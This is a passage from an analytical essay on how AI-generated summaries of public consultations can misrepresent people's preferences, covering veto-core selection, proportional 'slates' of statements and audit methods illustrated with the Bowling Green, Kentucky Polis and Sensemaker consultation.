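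- Sixty people prefer both B and C to A. They can block A, because 0.60 + 0.67 = 1.27.
- Forty people prefer both A and B to C. They can block C, because 0.40 + 0.67 = 1.07.
- Nobody prefers both A and C to B. The largest group with a shared alternative is the 40 people who prefer A, and they can't block B, because 0.40 + 0.33 = 0.73.

The core therefore contains only B, which also wins under pairwise majority and total rating.

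The core is often much less decisive. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), the core of a finite list always contains at least one option, but if people rank the options at random, it contains half the options on average. A statement in the core avoids strong collective objections, but it is not necessarily the best available.

With unlimited statements, the core can be empty, because there may always be another statement that everyone likes slightly better. Chooi and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, ε, and let a group block a statement only if the two shares add up to more than 1 + ε. A statement's *critical epsilon* is the smallest tolerance at which no group can block it, so lower is better. It is 0.27 for A, 0.07 for C and 0 for B.

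#### The sampling guarantee

The paper proves that, for any tolerance ε, at least a share ε of what the model tends to write will pass. The chance that at least one of 16 drafts passes is therefore at least 1 − (1 − ε)¹⁶, or 95% at the fairly loose tolerance of 0.17. The Habermas Machine's four batches contain 64 drafts in total, enough for a 96% chance at a tolerance of 0.05.

But the system also has to identify the right draft. Chooi and colleagues give a simple procedure for this:

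1. Ask the model for a large number of drafts.
2. Pick a person at random, ask which remaining draft they like least, and delete it.
3. Repeat step 2 until one draft is left.

The number of drafts this requires doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance. The paper proves that no procedure can do fundamentally better in the worst case. By its formula, a 95% guarantee at a tolerance of 0.1 takes about 10,800 drafts and almost as many answers from people, who would at first have to pick their least favourite from thousands of texts. That would be impractical in a real consultation, although a model could predict the answers, as the Habermas Machine's model does.

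#### Comparison with prompting a model

In simulations, far fewer drafts were enough. Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play 100 voters with different backgrounds, write one statement as each voter and rank all 100 from each voter's point of view. A related veto procedure picked a statement using only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. For comparison, the researchers prompted a GPT model to write its own common-ground statement, giving it varying amounts of information. The table gives the average critical epsilon for two of the six topics, first with mixed voters and then with only conservative ones.

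| Method | Abortion, mixed | Abortion, conservative | Healthcare, mixed | Healthcare, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto procedure | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Model given only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Model given the 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Model given statements and rankings | 0.003 | 0.198 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Model given descriptions of the voters | 0.003 | 0.107 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
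| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.175 | 0.008 | 0.043 |

The model that saw only the 20 statements is the closest to an ordinary AI summarizer. With mixed voters, it did almost as well as the veto procedure, since a difference of 0.01 amounts to one voter or one statement out of 100. With conservative voters, it did worse on abortion than a statement picked at random. Its critical epsilon there was 0.231, which could mean, for example, that 60% of the voters all preferred the same 63% of the statements to the one the model wrote. The researchers had expected trouble with conservative voters because developers train models to suit the general population. The model did much better on healthcare, so the risk of a poor statement seems greatest when a group has unusual views on a divisive topic.

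The Schulze method averaged 0.011 on abortion with mixed voters, more than ten times the veto procedure's figure. Both figures are tiny, so the objection to the Schulze method mainly concerns rare cases such as the insulting draft. Picking the statement with the most first choices averaged 0.087, worse than picking at random.

These results favour the veto procedure partly because critical epsilon measures exactly what the procedure is designed to achieve. The voters were also simulated, so the experiment doesn't show which statement real people would accept.

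The guarantee depends on which statements the model tends to write. A group with 30% of the people can block a statement only if its members all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. If the model rarely writes anything they like, they can block almost nothing. Whoever chooses the model and the prompt therefore influences how much power each group has. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters need to find the mix of statements broadly acceptable. A system that produces several statements could give different groups their own, but it would then not have to find one that all of them can accept.

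### Descriptions that change what people want

Comparing a summary with the preference data assumes that people's preferences stay the same while someone describes them. Revel and Pénigaud argue that they often don't, because what people say they want depends on the options they see and how they are asked. For example, a secret ballot protects voters from pressure and a public one makes them answerable to others, so the two can produce different results, and neither result is obviously the real one. People can likewise consider a published account of what "we" want when deciding what they want.

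The Habermas Machine provides some evidence for this. People converged when they worked on a shared statement, but not when they only read each other's opinions. They also converged in discussions where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than AI mediation in particular.

The effect can be large enough to change a decision. Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% before the discussions to 51% afterwards. A planner who required majority support would have rejected the policy before the discussions and adopted it afterwards. The assembly had no comparison group, so something other than the statements may have caused part of the change.

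The researchers checked whether groups moved towards "agree" more often when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no statistically significant link. But their estimate was positive, and its margin of error doesn't rule out a real effect.

There is a good case for using the later figure, because those people had considered other views. But it describes 200 people who, unlike the rest of the public, had deliberated. An official who said "the public supports this" based on that figure would be wrong, even if every participant endorsed the group's statement.

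Revel and Pénigaud still see considerable value in AI-written syntheses. People can answer in their own words and reject the question's framing, which a poll with fixed options doesn't allow. Confident speakers can't dominate, and far more people can take part than in a citizens' assembly, where typically 8% to 13% of those invited accept. They warn against binding uses partly because officials might dismiss anyone who objects as opposing the people's will.

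They also doubt that the Habermas Machine can handle large groups, because they believe it needs a separately trained model for each participant. The 2024 paper describes a single model that takes each person's opinion as input, so this obstacle seems smaller than they suggest. But the researchers never tested groups of more than five.

Others object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organized around consensus. Many people also may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, though they did not see what such a system produces.

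Some newer work reduces what people have to do. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can now combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back for each round, so it proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, had already trained models to stand in for participants in the Habermas Machine's task. They judge a stand-in by whether the final statement is as good for the participants as if they had taken part themselves, not by whether it writes the same words.

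That is a sensible test if people's preferences are fixed. But if people form their views partly by responding to a draft, a stand-in trained on their earlier opinions can't reliably predict the views they would have formed. It could also endorse a statement the person has never read.

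## Slates of statements with a guarantee of proportional representation

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can accept. If people disagree deeply, such a statement may be vague or may not exist, and a planner might learn more from several conflicting statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes summarizing a group's opinions as a *slate*, a short list of statements that together represent the group. The approach is called generative because a language model writes the options instead of people choosing from a fixed list. The paper also proves that the slate represents people in proportion to their numbers, provided the model answers two kinds of question perfectly. The figures below come from the latest version of the paper, revised since 2023.

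### Balanced justified representation

Suppose that 100 people have given their opinions and the slate will contain five statements. Each statement then stands for 20 people. The slate satisfies *balanced justified representation* if there is some way to assign 20 people to each statement so that no group can make the following complaint:

- the group has at least 20 members,
- all of them would rate some unlisted statement at or above a certain level,
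- each of them rates their assigned statement below that level.

The ratings measure how well a statement captures a person's whole view. With n people and k statements, a group must have at least n/k members.

In other words, for any unlisted statement and any rating, at most 19 of the people who would give the statement at least that rating can have an assigned statement they rate lower than that. If 60 people share a view that one statement would capture "excellently", at least 41 of them must have an assigned statement that does so too. In a group of exactly 20, the guarantee covers only one member, and it doesn't apply to a group of 19. Protecting views held by 2% of people would require a slate of 50 statements.

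The assignment has to be balanced because a slate could otherwise misrepresent how many people hold each view. Suppose 80 people support a plan and 20 oppose it, but the slate has one statement in favour and four against. If all 80 supporters could be assigned to the statement in favour, nobody would have a complaint. A balanced assignment gives each statement 20 people, so the other 60 supporters are assigned to statements they reject and can object.

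Each person is assigned just one statement, which discourages vagueness. For example, suppose a slate of two statements has to represent two people. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and there are also two vague statements that both people rate 2. A method that adds up each person's ratings of the whole slate would pick the vague pair, which gives each person 4 points instead of 3. Balanced justified representation requires the two specific statements.

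### How the algorithm builds a slate

For 100 people and five statements, the algorithm works like this:

1. Ask the model for the statement that best serves some group of 20 people. This is the statement with the highest 20th-best rating among everyone who is still unassigned.
2. Assign it to the 20 people who would rate it highest.
3. Remove those people and repeat until the slate has five statements.

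To try this on the 100 people choosing among A, B and C, we assume the only possible statements are "choose A", "choose B" and "choose C". Of these people, 40 prefer A, 35 prefer C and 25 prefer B, and everyone rates their favourite 10.

| Round | Statement | Who is assigned to it | Lowest rating among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose A | 20 who prefer A | 10 |
| 2 | Choose A | 20 who prefer A | 10 |
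| 3 | Choose C | 20 who prefer C | 10 |
| 4 | Choose B | 20 who prefer B | 10 |
| 5 | Choose B | 15 who prefer C and 5 who prefer B | 6 |

The first four rounds could come in any order because all of these statements tie. In the last round, B beats C because C's remaining supporters give B a 6, while B's remaining supporters give C only a 5.

The slate now has two statements for B and one for C, although more people prefer C. A slate with two for C and one for B would also satisfy the definition, since only five people could complain about it. So the number of statements for a view is only a rough guide to how many people hold it. A real model could do better in the fifth round by writing a new statement for the last 20 people, such as "choose B or C, but not A".

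### Where the proof needs perfect answers

Suppose 20 people would all rate some unlisted statement 5 or higher. Just before the algorithm assigned the first of them to a statement, all 20 were unassigned, so a statement with a 20th-best rating of at least 5 was available. The model had to write the best statement by this measure, so the one it wrote also had a 20th-best rating of at least 5. The algorithm then assigned that statement to the 20 people who rated it highest, so all of them, including the first person, rated it 5 or higher. At least one member of the group therefore has no complaint. The same argument works for any other rating.

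This argument assumes that the model perfectly answers two kinds of question, which Fish and colleagues call queries. A *generative query* asks for a statement that serves a group, and the proof assumes that the model finds the best of all the statements anyone could write. A *discriminative query* asks how a particular person would rate a particular statement, and the proof assumes that the model is always right, even though the person has never seen the statement.

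In a large consultation, the model may also be unable to read everyone's opinions at once. Fish and colleagues prove that it can read a random sample in each round instead, if people's preferences have some structure. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of participants, but it does grow with roughly the fourth power of the number of statements, so a slate of ten statements needs a sample about 16 times as large as a slate of five.

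### How accurate the queries were

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o for both queries and tested them on the opinions of 100 US residents about abortion policy. Each person had answered open questions and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers hid one of the five ratings and had the model predict it from the person's other answers.

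The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was still 83.3% when both ratings were of the same statement, so the model was not merely predicting which statements were popular.

These predictions used each person's ratings of the other four statements and their reasons for those ratings. A government consultation normally collects only written answers, so predictions made from them would probably be worse.

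GPT-4o did poorly on the generative query because it was bad at finding people who could agree, so the researchers used a separate clustering program to find like-minded groups. GPT-4o then wrote a statement for each group, and the system kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

They tested the writing step on 1,000 random groups of four people, comparing the model's statement with the four members' own. They scored each statement by its lowest predicted rating within the group. The model's statement beat all four members' statements 61% of the time, and the best of four attempts did so 79% of the time. But these scores came from GPT-4o's own predictions. The test also can't show how close the statements came to the best possible one, which is what the proof requires, because nobody knows what that would be.

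### The abortion-policy trial

The 100 people who supplied the opinions took part in August 2024 through Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. The researchers matched them to the US population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. This table compares the resulting slate with the example statements these people had rated highest. Some counts are fractions because the researchers counted anyone with tied top ratings partly toward each tied statement.

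| Position | Statements on the slate | People the statements stand for | People closest to a similar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, as a woman's own decision | 3 | 60 | 59.7 |
| Illegal in most cases | 1 | 20 | 15.0 |
| Not for birth control, but legal in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life | 1 | 20 | 17.0 |
| Legal in the first trimester and restricted afterwards | 0 | 0 | 8.3 |

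The proportions are about right, but the slate leaves out the position held by around eight people, which the definition allows. The three statements in favour of legal abortion are almost identical, so a reader who didn't know that each one stood for 20 people might think they were redundant.

A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the slate and a baseline slate of five statements, which GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original answers.

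| How well the assigned statement captured the person's view | Algorithm's slate | Single-prompt slate |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 people | 28 people |
| Less than "well" (below 3) | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The main result is that 84 of the 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. But the researchers assigned people to statements after seeing everyone's ratings, and chose the assignment with the highest average rating. The definition allows this, and they did the same for the baseline. The scores therefore measure how well five statements can fit 100 people when the matching is done afterwards, which is easier than predicting which statement will suit whom.

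The single-prompt baseline did nearly as well, and the difference of six people (84 against 78) could be chance. The slates differed more in their proportions. Only two of the baseline's five statements supported broadly legal abortion, so a planner who took each statement to represent 20% of people would have estimated support for that position at 40% instead of about 60%. The prompt's wording partly explains this, since it asked for five different beliefs and did not mention proportions.

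Fish and colleagues also looked for groups with a complaint by testing each slate against the statements on the other. For the algorithm's slate, the largest such group had five people, who felt that a statement supporting a total ban captured their view "exceptionally" and rated their assigned statement lower. For the baseline, the largest group had nine. Both are far short of the 20 needed for a violation, but the test covered only five alternatives to each slate, and the guarantee is supposed to cover every possible statement.

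### Imperfect queries and a word limit

In a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out what remains of the guarantee when the model makes mistakes. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. If 41 people share 164 words, each person controls four, so a 40-word statement needs ten supporters. A large group can therefore have one detailed statement instead of three near-copies.

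The new guarantee depends on four kinds of error:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- γ is the number of supporters the model's statement has, as a share of the number the best statement would have.
- δ is how far those supporters' ratings can fall below the level requested.
- μ measures how much the model undershoots the length limit, where 1 means it makes full use of the words allowed.

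A group now has a valid complaint only if it is 1/(γμ) times as large as before and its members rate their assigned statement more than 2β + δ points below the level at which they all rate the alternative.

Suppose that β is 1, γ is 0.8, δ is 0 and μ is 1. A group that needed 20 people now needs 25, and a two-point gap between their ratings of an unlisted statement and their assigned one is no longer grounds for complaint. If β is 2 and the other values stay the same, 25 people could all rate an unlisted statement 6 ("exceptionally") and their assigned one 2 ("moderately") without violating the guarantee. A β this large is a realistic concern, because β has to cover the largest prediction error, and the average error in the abortion study was already 0.93.

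Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer a better guarantee against errors in the ratings. The guarantee covers the worst case, however, and in simulations with random errors the algorithm did much better than that.

They then built a working system, PROSE, which needs only a text from each person and a word limit. They tested it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, two about birth control and one about an obesity medication. A fourth test used suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, from 41 people on Polis, a platform where participants vote on one another's statements. The researchers selected these people so that their suggestions would overlap.

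In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average rating, on a scale of 1 to 6, of people's assigned statements. The second is the percentage of 100 alternative statements that gave some group a valid complaint.

| Method | Birth control, evenly spread ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Obesity medication | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42, 19% | 3.87, 14% | 3.39, 10% | 3.54, 5% |
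| Five statements of any length | 3.05, 31% | 3.11, 34% | 3.20, 20% | 2.76, 22% |
| Cluster people, then write | 3.14, 30% | 3.28, 23% | 3.02, 17% | 2.79, 37% |
| Single prompt with the texts | 2.76, 65% | 3.10, 36% | 2.75, 39% | 3.06, 13% |
| Single prompt without the texts | 2.58, 68% | 2.77, 41% | 3.15, 19% | 2.54, 32% |

PROSE had the highest average and the fewest violations every time. This time the single prompts asked for a proportional slate, so asking for one is evidently not enough. PROSE's slates still had some violations, which perfect queries would have ruled out. The alternatives also came from PROSE's own run, which may have made its results look better, because it had already considered and rejected many of them.

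The ratings of these slates are predictions by GPT-4o, not ratings by actual reviewers or residents. The predictions came from a slower and more careful prompt than the one in PROSE. Boehmer and colleagues report a fairly low correlation between the two prompts' predictions, so at least one prompt must predict people's opinions poorly. The obesity results are also odd, since the model did better without the reviews than with them. However, people whom PROSE assigned to the same statement had usually given the drug similar star ratings. PROSE was not given the star ratings, so this is some evidence that it interpreted the reviews correctly.

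### Representing a population with simulated people

PROSE took between 31 and 65 minutes to produce each slate, which is acceptable for a consultation but much too slow for a chatbot. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) consider a chatbot that answers contentious questions by consulting simulated people, each a language model imitating a real individual. They ask how few simulations are enough to represent a whole population.

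The method limits how many people it consults in two steps. It first simulates a random sample of the population. For each question, a program that needs little compute then predicts roughly what every simulated person would say, and the system consults only about ten of them, whose predicted answers represent the rest in proportion. This standard of proportionality is related to balanced justified representation, but the system selects from the simulated people's answers instead of writing new statements for groups.

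The number of simulations grows very slowly with the population. If a group may need to be up to three percentage points larger before it can claim one of the ten answers (13% instead of 10%), and the guarantee should hold with 95% probability, the formula is

n = ln(2 × 10 × population / 0.05) / (2 × 0.03²).

This gives about 9,700 simulations for a city of 100,000 people and 16,000 for a world of 8 billion. (The paper puts the second figure at roughly 9,000, which doesn't match its formula.) The sample has to be random, but people choose whether to take part in a government consultation.

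The proof also allows for errors in the simulations and in the program that predicts their answers, and the guarantee weakens as either kind of error grows. The experiments measured only the prediction errors. Kraiczy and colleagues simulated 310 participants in a discussion on Remesh and users of a Reddit forum where people ask for personal advice, then checked whether the selected answers represented all the simulated ones. Their method did better than random selection and a standard clustering method, but it met the test for representation less often as the number of answers rose from three to ten. They suggest this is because a larger slate has to represent smaller groups, for which prediction errors matter more.

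One example shows how much a proportional slate can leave out. The question was whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethics or politics when investing. About 80% of the simulated people were on the side that agreed. With four answers on the slate, a group needs 25% of the people to claim one, so the slate that met the standard contained no answer that disagreed. The two competing methods included disagreement but did not meet the standard, because this left too few answers for the large group that agreed.

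A chatbot would still have to combine the selected answers into one reply, a step the paper leaves to future work. That reply would be an ordinary AI summary, with no guarantee of proportionality.

### What a planner can do with a slate

A planner can use a slate to see which large groups of opinion exist and roughly how big they are. Ordinary summaries often omit this, as Canada's did in describing "many" people as sceptical. A slate of five statements is not suited to finding a rare but decisive objection.

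A slate also doesn't choose a policy. Suppose a legislator is deciding between limiting abortion after 15 weeks and after 24. None of the five statements from the trial mentions a number of weeks, and none shows how the 60 people who want abortion to be legal would feel about either limit. Similarly, the slate for A, B and C gives two statements each to A and B but doesn't show that A's supporters rate B at 7, so a planner who broke the tie in favour of A would lose 340 points.

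The guarantee fails if the predicted ratings are biased against a group, and the failure doesn't show in those ratings. Suppose 30 of 100 residents work night shifts and would rate "run buses all night" 6 and every statement on the slate 2. If the model predicts that they would rate the night-bus statement only 3 and "improve public transport" 5, the algorithm will assign them to the general statement and may never list the one about night buses.

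Fish and colleagues measured the overall accuracy of the predictions. They say that researchers still need to study bias against particular groups and viewpoints before anyone uses the method for important decisions. Boehmer and colleagues also list bias among the risks and say the method should at most inform decisions, not automate them.

Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard that doesn't depend on predictions. Participants would rate the slate and each other's statements, and the planner would adopt the slate only if none of those statements gave a large enough group a valid complaint. If even one night-shift worker had written "run buses all night", the other 29 could expose the problem by rating it. With 100 people this would take 10,400 ratings, so in a large consultation the planner would have to ask each person to rate only a sample of the statements.

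## How to check a summary against the preference data

Fish and colleagues' safeguard works only if participants come back to rate one another's statements. Most consultations end once people have answered, so an official who wants to check a summary has only the responses, the summary and sometimes the model that wrote it. The official can still use these to look for false statements, unstated rules, omissions and selection, but no single check finds all four.

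### Wrong figures

If people voted or gave ratings, the most reliable check is to recompute the results:

1. Write down the aggregation rule, including which votes count, before looking at any totals.
2. Apply the rule to the full data in code.
3. Compare the output with every figure in the summary, and with every phrase that implies a figure, such as "most people" or "strong support".

An analyst who has the data file can usually do this in a few hours.

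A 2025 survey about the future of Bowling Green, Kentucky, is a good case for this check. Early that year, the surrounding Warren County asked residents what the city should be like in 2050. Residents submitted ideas on Polis and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Sensemaker, a toolkit from Google's Jigsaw unit, then used the Gemini model to sort the ideas and write summaries. The county released the resulting report on April 15 (Bowling Green Daily News, *BG 2050 findings revealed*, 2025), and volunteers were to base recommendations to county leaders on it.

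Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, the designers' copy of the report, reports 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes over 33 days. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* adds a count of 3,940 ideas. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) rounds these figures to nearly 8,000 residents and about 4,000 ideas, and Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* gives "7,700+" residents. The figures are consistent, but they all come from organizations that ran the project or supplied its software.

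A reader can check some of the report's figures without the votes. The consultation ran from February 14 to March 17, which is 32 days, not 33. The report divides the ideas into 70 subtopics, whose counts add up to 3,948, eight more than the number of ideas. Sensemaker can assign an idea to several topics, but if it gave every idea at least one subtopic, at most eight ideas got a second. An idea about late buses for hospital staff would therefore probably count towards transport or healthcare, but not both.

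Other figures are impossible to confirm. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), an analysis of the records of 119 Polis conversations, notes that Polis usually recognizes people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies can count as several participants. Bowling Green's organizers collected no personal information, so they probably can't show that 7,890 different residents took part.

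People cast an average of 131 votes each, compared with 32.5 in the median conversation that Gelauff analysed. A few very persistent people may have cast a large share of the votes. To test whether this affected the results, one could recompute them with each person weighted equally.

The report says its conclusions "should be verified before use for decision making", but nobody appears to have published a recomputation of them. It also says the full data set will be made public, though the data table in Polygraph's copy lists no ideas.

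There is plenty to check. According to Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, the head of the county government said that redeveloping the riverfront had "over 80% positive feedback". That could be true or false depending on how he combined the votes. Suppose residents voted on three ideas for the riverfront (these numbers are invented):

| Idea | Agree | Disagree | Pass | Share who agree |
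|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a park | 900 | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| Build shops | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% |
| Build apartments | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% |

Adding up all the votes gives 1,010 in favor out of 1,200, or 84% support. Leaving out the passes raises support to 89%, while averaging the support for each of the three ideas gives 67%. An official could truthfully cite 84% support for redevelopment to justify the apartments, which only half of voters want.

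The report's claim of "strong support" for more arts and culture also needs checking. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, Sensemaker bases its overview on themes that the model finds in the text of the ideas, without using the votes. If Sensemaker wrote the report's highlights this way, "strong support" could mean that many residents suggested arts projects, rather than that many voted for them. The claim may still be true, and anyone with the votes could check it.

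Polis data contain several traps for whoever does this. Gelauff found that:

- Exported files include votes on ideas that moderators rejected, although Polis ignores those votes when it groups participants.
- Polis automatically records authors as agreeing with their own ideas. Where he could predict authors' views from their other votes, 18.5% seemed likely to disagree with what they had submitted.
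- The Polis database stores "agree" as −1, while exported files store it as +1. Anyone who confuses the two will reverse every result.

Recomputing the results also can't recover votes that people never cast. The average participant in Bowling Green voted on about 3% of the ideas. Polis normally shows popular ideas more often. If two ideas have ten votes each and are otherwise equal, one that everyone likes gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone dislikes. A bug switched this off from March 2025 to July 2026, so the selection method may have changed midway through Bowling Green's consultation. The number of "agree" votes an idea gets therefore depends partly on how often Polis showed it, so the percentage of its voters who agreed is a fairer measure.

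### Claims that nobody made

When a claim has no figure to recompute, such as "residents worry about flooding", an official can look for the responses behind it. Sensemaker links its descriptions of common ground and differences of opinion to the statements it used, so readers can see each statement's text and votes. Its overview has no such links. Jigsaw has also had people and models check the output for fabricated claims, but its documentation gives no error rate.

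An official can check a summary quickly because they need to open links only for the claims that affect the decision. They should make sure that each linked response supports the claim and doesn't just mention the same subject.

Readers can follow a summary's links to the original responses to catch invented claims, but the links won't show them what the summary left out. In the example of the 100 people choosing between A, B and C, the claim "A has the most first choices" could link to 40 genuine ballots. An official could open every one, find nothing wrong and still choose A, the worst option by total rating. Listing the responses that no claim links to would help, but only if the tool links each claim to all the responses that support it, not just a few examples.

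Mahajan's comparison of key phrases is a quick way to find content the AI may have made up. Any phrase that appears in the summary but in none of the submissions deserves a closer look.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a much fuller record, the Participation Ledger. It would link each contribution from the public to the change it caused in an AI system, and to a test that anyone could rerun on later versions to see whether the change was still there. It would also record how organizers recruited and paid participants, and what the participants consented to. Mushkani based the design on documents from four urban projects in which residents did tasks such as rating images of streets. He checked that the data format works, but has not tested the ledger in use.

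The ledger tracks changes to AI systems, but a government could adapt it to track claims in summaries. An entry might link one resident's request for night buses to a sentence in the summary and then to a measure in the transport plan. The government could then check whether each new draft still mentioned night buses. A record like this might have shown whether any measures in Canada's AI strategy came from the consultation. It would still miss any response that nobody had linked to a sentence or a measure.

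### Unstated rules

Recomputing the result under several reasonable rules shows whether the choice of rule matters. If every rule produces the same winner, an official can act on a summary that doesn't name one. Otherwise, somebody has to choose a rule and defend it.

Bowling Green's planners have already applied a second rule to the votes. *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a document for the county's next comprehensive plan, uses a "Consensus Index" that measures how evenly support is spread across groups of voters. It labels each cluster of ideas as having broad support, shared opposition or polarized reactions.

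The index can disagree with a simple count. Suppose 80% of voters belong to one group and 20% to another, and an idea has 90% support in the first and 15% in the second. Its overall support is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 15% = 75%.

The idea is popular under one rule and polarizing under the other. A planner would adopt it if looking for majority support, but not if looking for common ground.

Outsiders would struggle to reproduce the index. The document's methodology section gives no formula, and the labels depend on how voters are divided into groups. If those are Polis's groups, analysts can take them from the exported file but can't confirm them, because Polis updates the groups throughout a conversation, starting each time from the previous result, and exports only the final version. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, he got the same number as Polis in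 70 of 112 conversations. He does not claim that his numbers were more correct. Polis also always looks for at least two groups, even among people who mostly agree.

Sensemaker uses an unstated rule to label agreement on each subtopic as "high", "moderately high", "moderately low" or "low". It compares agreement across subtopics, so a subtopic could be labelled "low" even if most people supported most of the ideas in it.

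The first report's highlights describe what residents wanted on each topic but not what they opposed. The second analysis, *Community Sentiment Analysis*, found clear opposition to more billboards along Interstate 65 and mostly negative reactions to branding the city as an "AI capital". According to its methodology section, it did not check the first report's figures.

### Omissions

#### Auditing a random sample

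If a consultation collected only written answers, an official can compare the summary with a random sample of them. The design below is a proposal, but the UK's Department for Transport did something similar when it had people assign themes without seeing the ones its tool assigned.

1. Finish the summary first, so that nobody can edit it to suit the sample.
2. Have a program draw responses at random from everything people submitted.
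3. Ask one person, who hasn't read the summary, to list the main points in each response.
4. Ask a second person to check whether the summary includes those points.

Splitting the last two steps between two people reduces anchoring, because the first person can't read the responses through the summary's categories.

The sample has to come from all the responses. Before measuring coverage in Canada's consultation, Mahajan removed submissions that were in French, were very short or seemed off-topic. His method may have required this, but it means his results can't show whether the official summaries covered people who wrote in French.

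Even a small sample can rule out large omissions. If the summary fails to represent 10% of responses, the chance that all 29 responses in a random sample are represented is

0.9²⁹ = 0.047.

An official who finds no omissions among 29 responses can rule out an omission rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out smaller rates requires checking more responses.

| Share of unrepresented responses to rule out | Sample needed, if all are represented |
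|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If one response in the sample is unrepresented, these numbers no longer apply. An official who wants to allow for one failure and still rule out 10% should plan to read 46 responses from the start. Reading more only after a failure would make the test too lenient.

The same method can test a claim about support. Suppose a summary states that 60% of respondents support a proposal, but only 42 of 100 sampled responses do. The 95% confidence interval is

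0.42 ± 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100) = 0.42 ± 0.097,

or about 32% to 52%. That contradicts the claim of 60%, but it doesn't rule out a slim majority. If the official's rule is to adopt anything with majority support, they need a larger sample. About 150 responses would be enough if the share stayed at 42%.

These calculations assume that the two readers make no mistakes, but the modest F1 scores between reviewers of UK consultations suggest that they will make some. A second pair of readers could reread part of the sample to show how much this matters.

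The audit's main weakness is that small random samples often miss rare points. The official can use coverage scores and trained judges to find more responses to read, but should keep those responses out of the random sample, because adding responses that a program flagged would inflate the estimated omission rate.

#### Reconstructing the result

A sample audit shows that something is missing, but not whether including it would change the decision. Reconstruction tests this more directly by having someone who has read only the summary predict results that the official has withheld, such as which option won or which of two ideas had more support. This test is also a proposal. In a related test, Fish and colleagues hid one of each person's ratings and had a model predict it, but they were testing the model's predictions, not a summary.

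The questions need to be chosen carefully because some are easy to answer without the summary. In the Polis conversations that Gelauff analysed, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author had more agreement than disagreement. A reader who always predicted "more people agreed" would be right about four times out of five. It is better to ask which of two ideas had the higher percentage of agreement, since guessing would then be right half the time. Someone who gets 15 out of 20 such questions right probably isn't guessing, because the chance of doing that well by luck is about 2%.

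People who correctly predict residents' preferences after reading the summary may still be relying on general knowledge. Most people could guess, for example, that residents like parks more than billboards. The official should therefore give the same test to people who have read only the consultation's questions, and credit the summary only with how much better its readers do. Using a language model as the reader is cheaper but riskier, because its training data may include the published results.

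For the 100 people, the official could ask readers of the summary which option has the highest total rating. Readers who know only the first choices would probably name A instead of B. If readers say they can't tell, the summary has left out something they need, though their answer may not show what.

The test checks only what its questions cover. A summary that says only "B wins" could pass a test about the winner while omitting every reason and objection. Reconstruction also requires results to withhold, so it can't work for a consultation that collected only written answers unless someone first counts the opinions in them. The answers to Scotland's multiple-choice questions would have been ideal results to withhold.

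### Selection

#### Altering the data

The remaining checks look for selection by testing the tool that wrote the summary. An official changes the data in a known way, runs the tool again and sees whether the summary changes as it should. Revel and Pénigaud give a reason for doing this when they argue that a reasonable representation of what people want must respond to real changes in their preferences.

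Researchers have published related tests. For the 2025 workshop paper on comments to US agencies, they kept each comment the same and changed its supposed author. Changing the opinions themselves to check a consultation summary is only a proposal.

A correct summary could report that a majority of the 100 people prefers C to A, by 60 to 40. If the official removes the 25 people who rank B first, A beats C by 40 to 35. If the tool still reports a majority for C after that change, its summary doesn't match the votes.

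The official could also test whether the tool favours the largest group by switching six of A's supporters to C, which leaves A with 34 first choices and C with 41. If the summary described A's case most fully before the change and C's after it, its emphasis probably depends on group size. If it still describes A's case most fully, the tool may be responding to A's name, its place in the list or the wording of its supporters' arguments. Swapping the labels on A and C would help separate these explanations.

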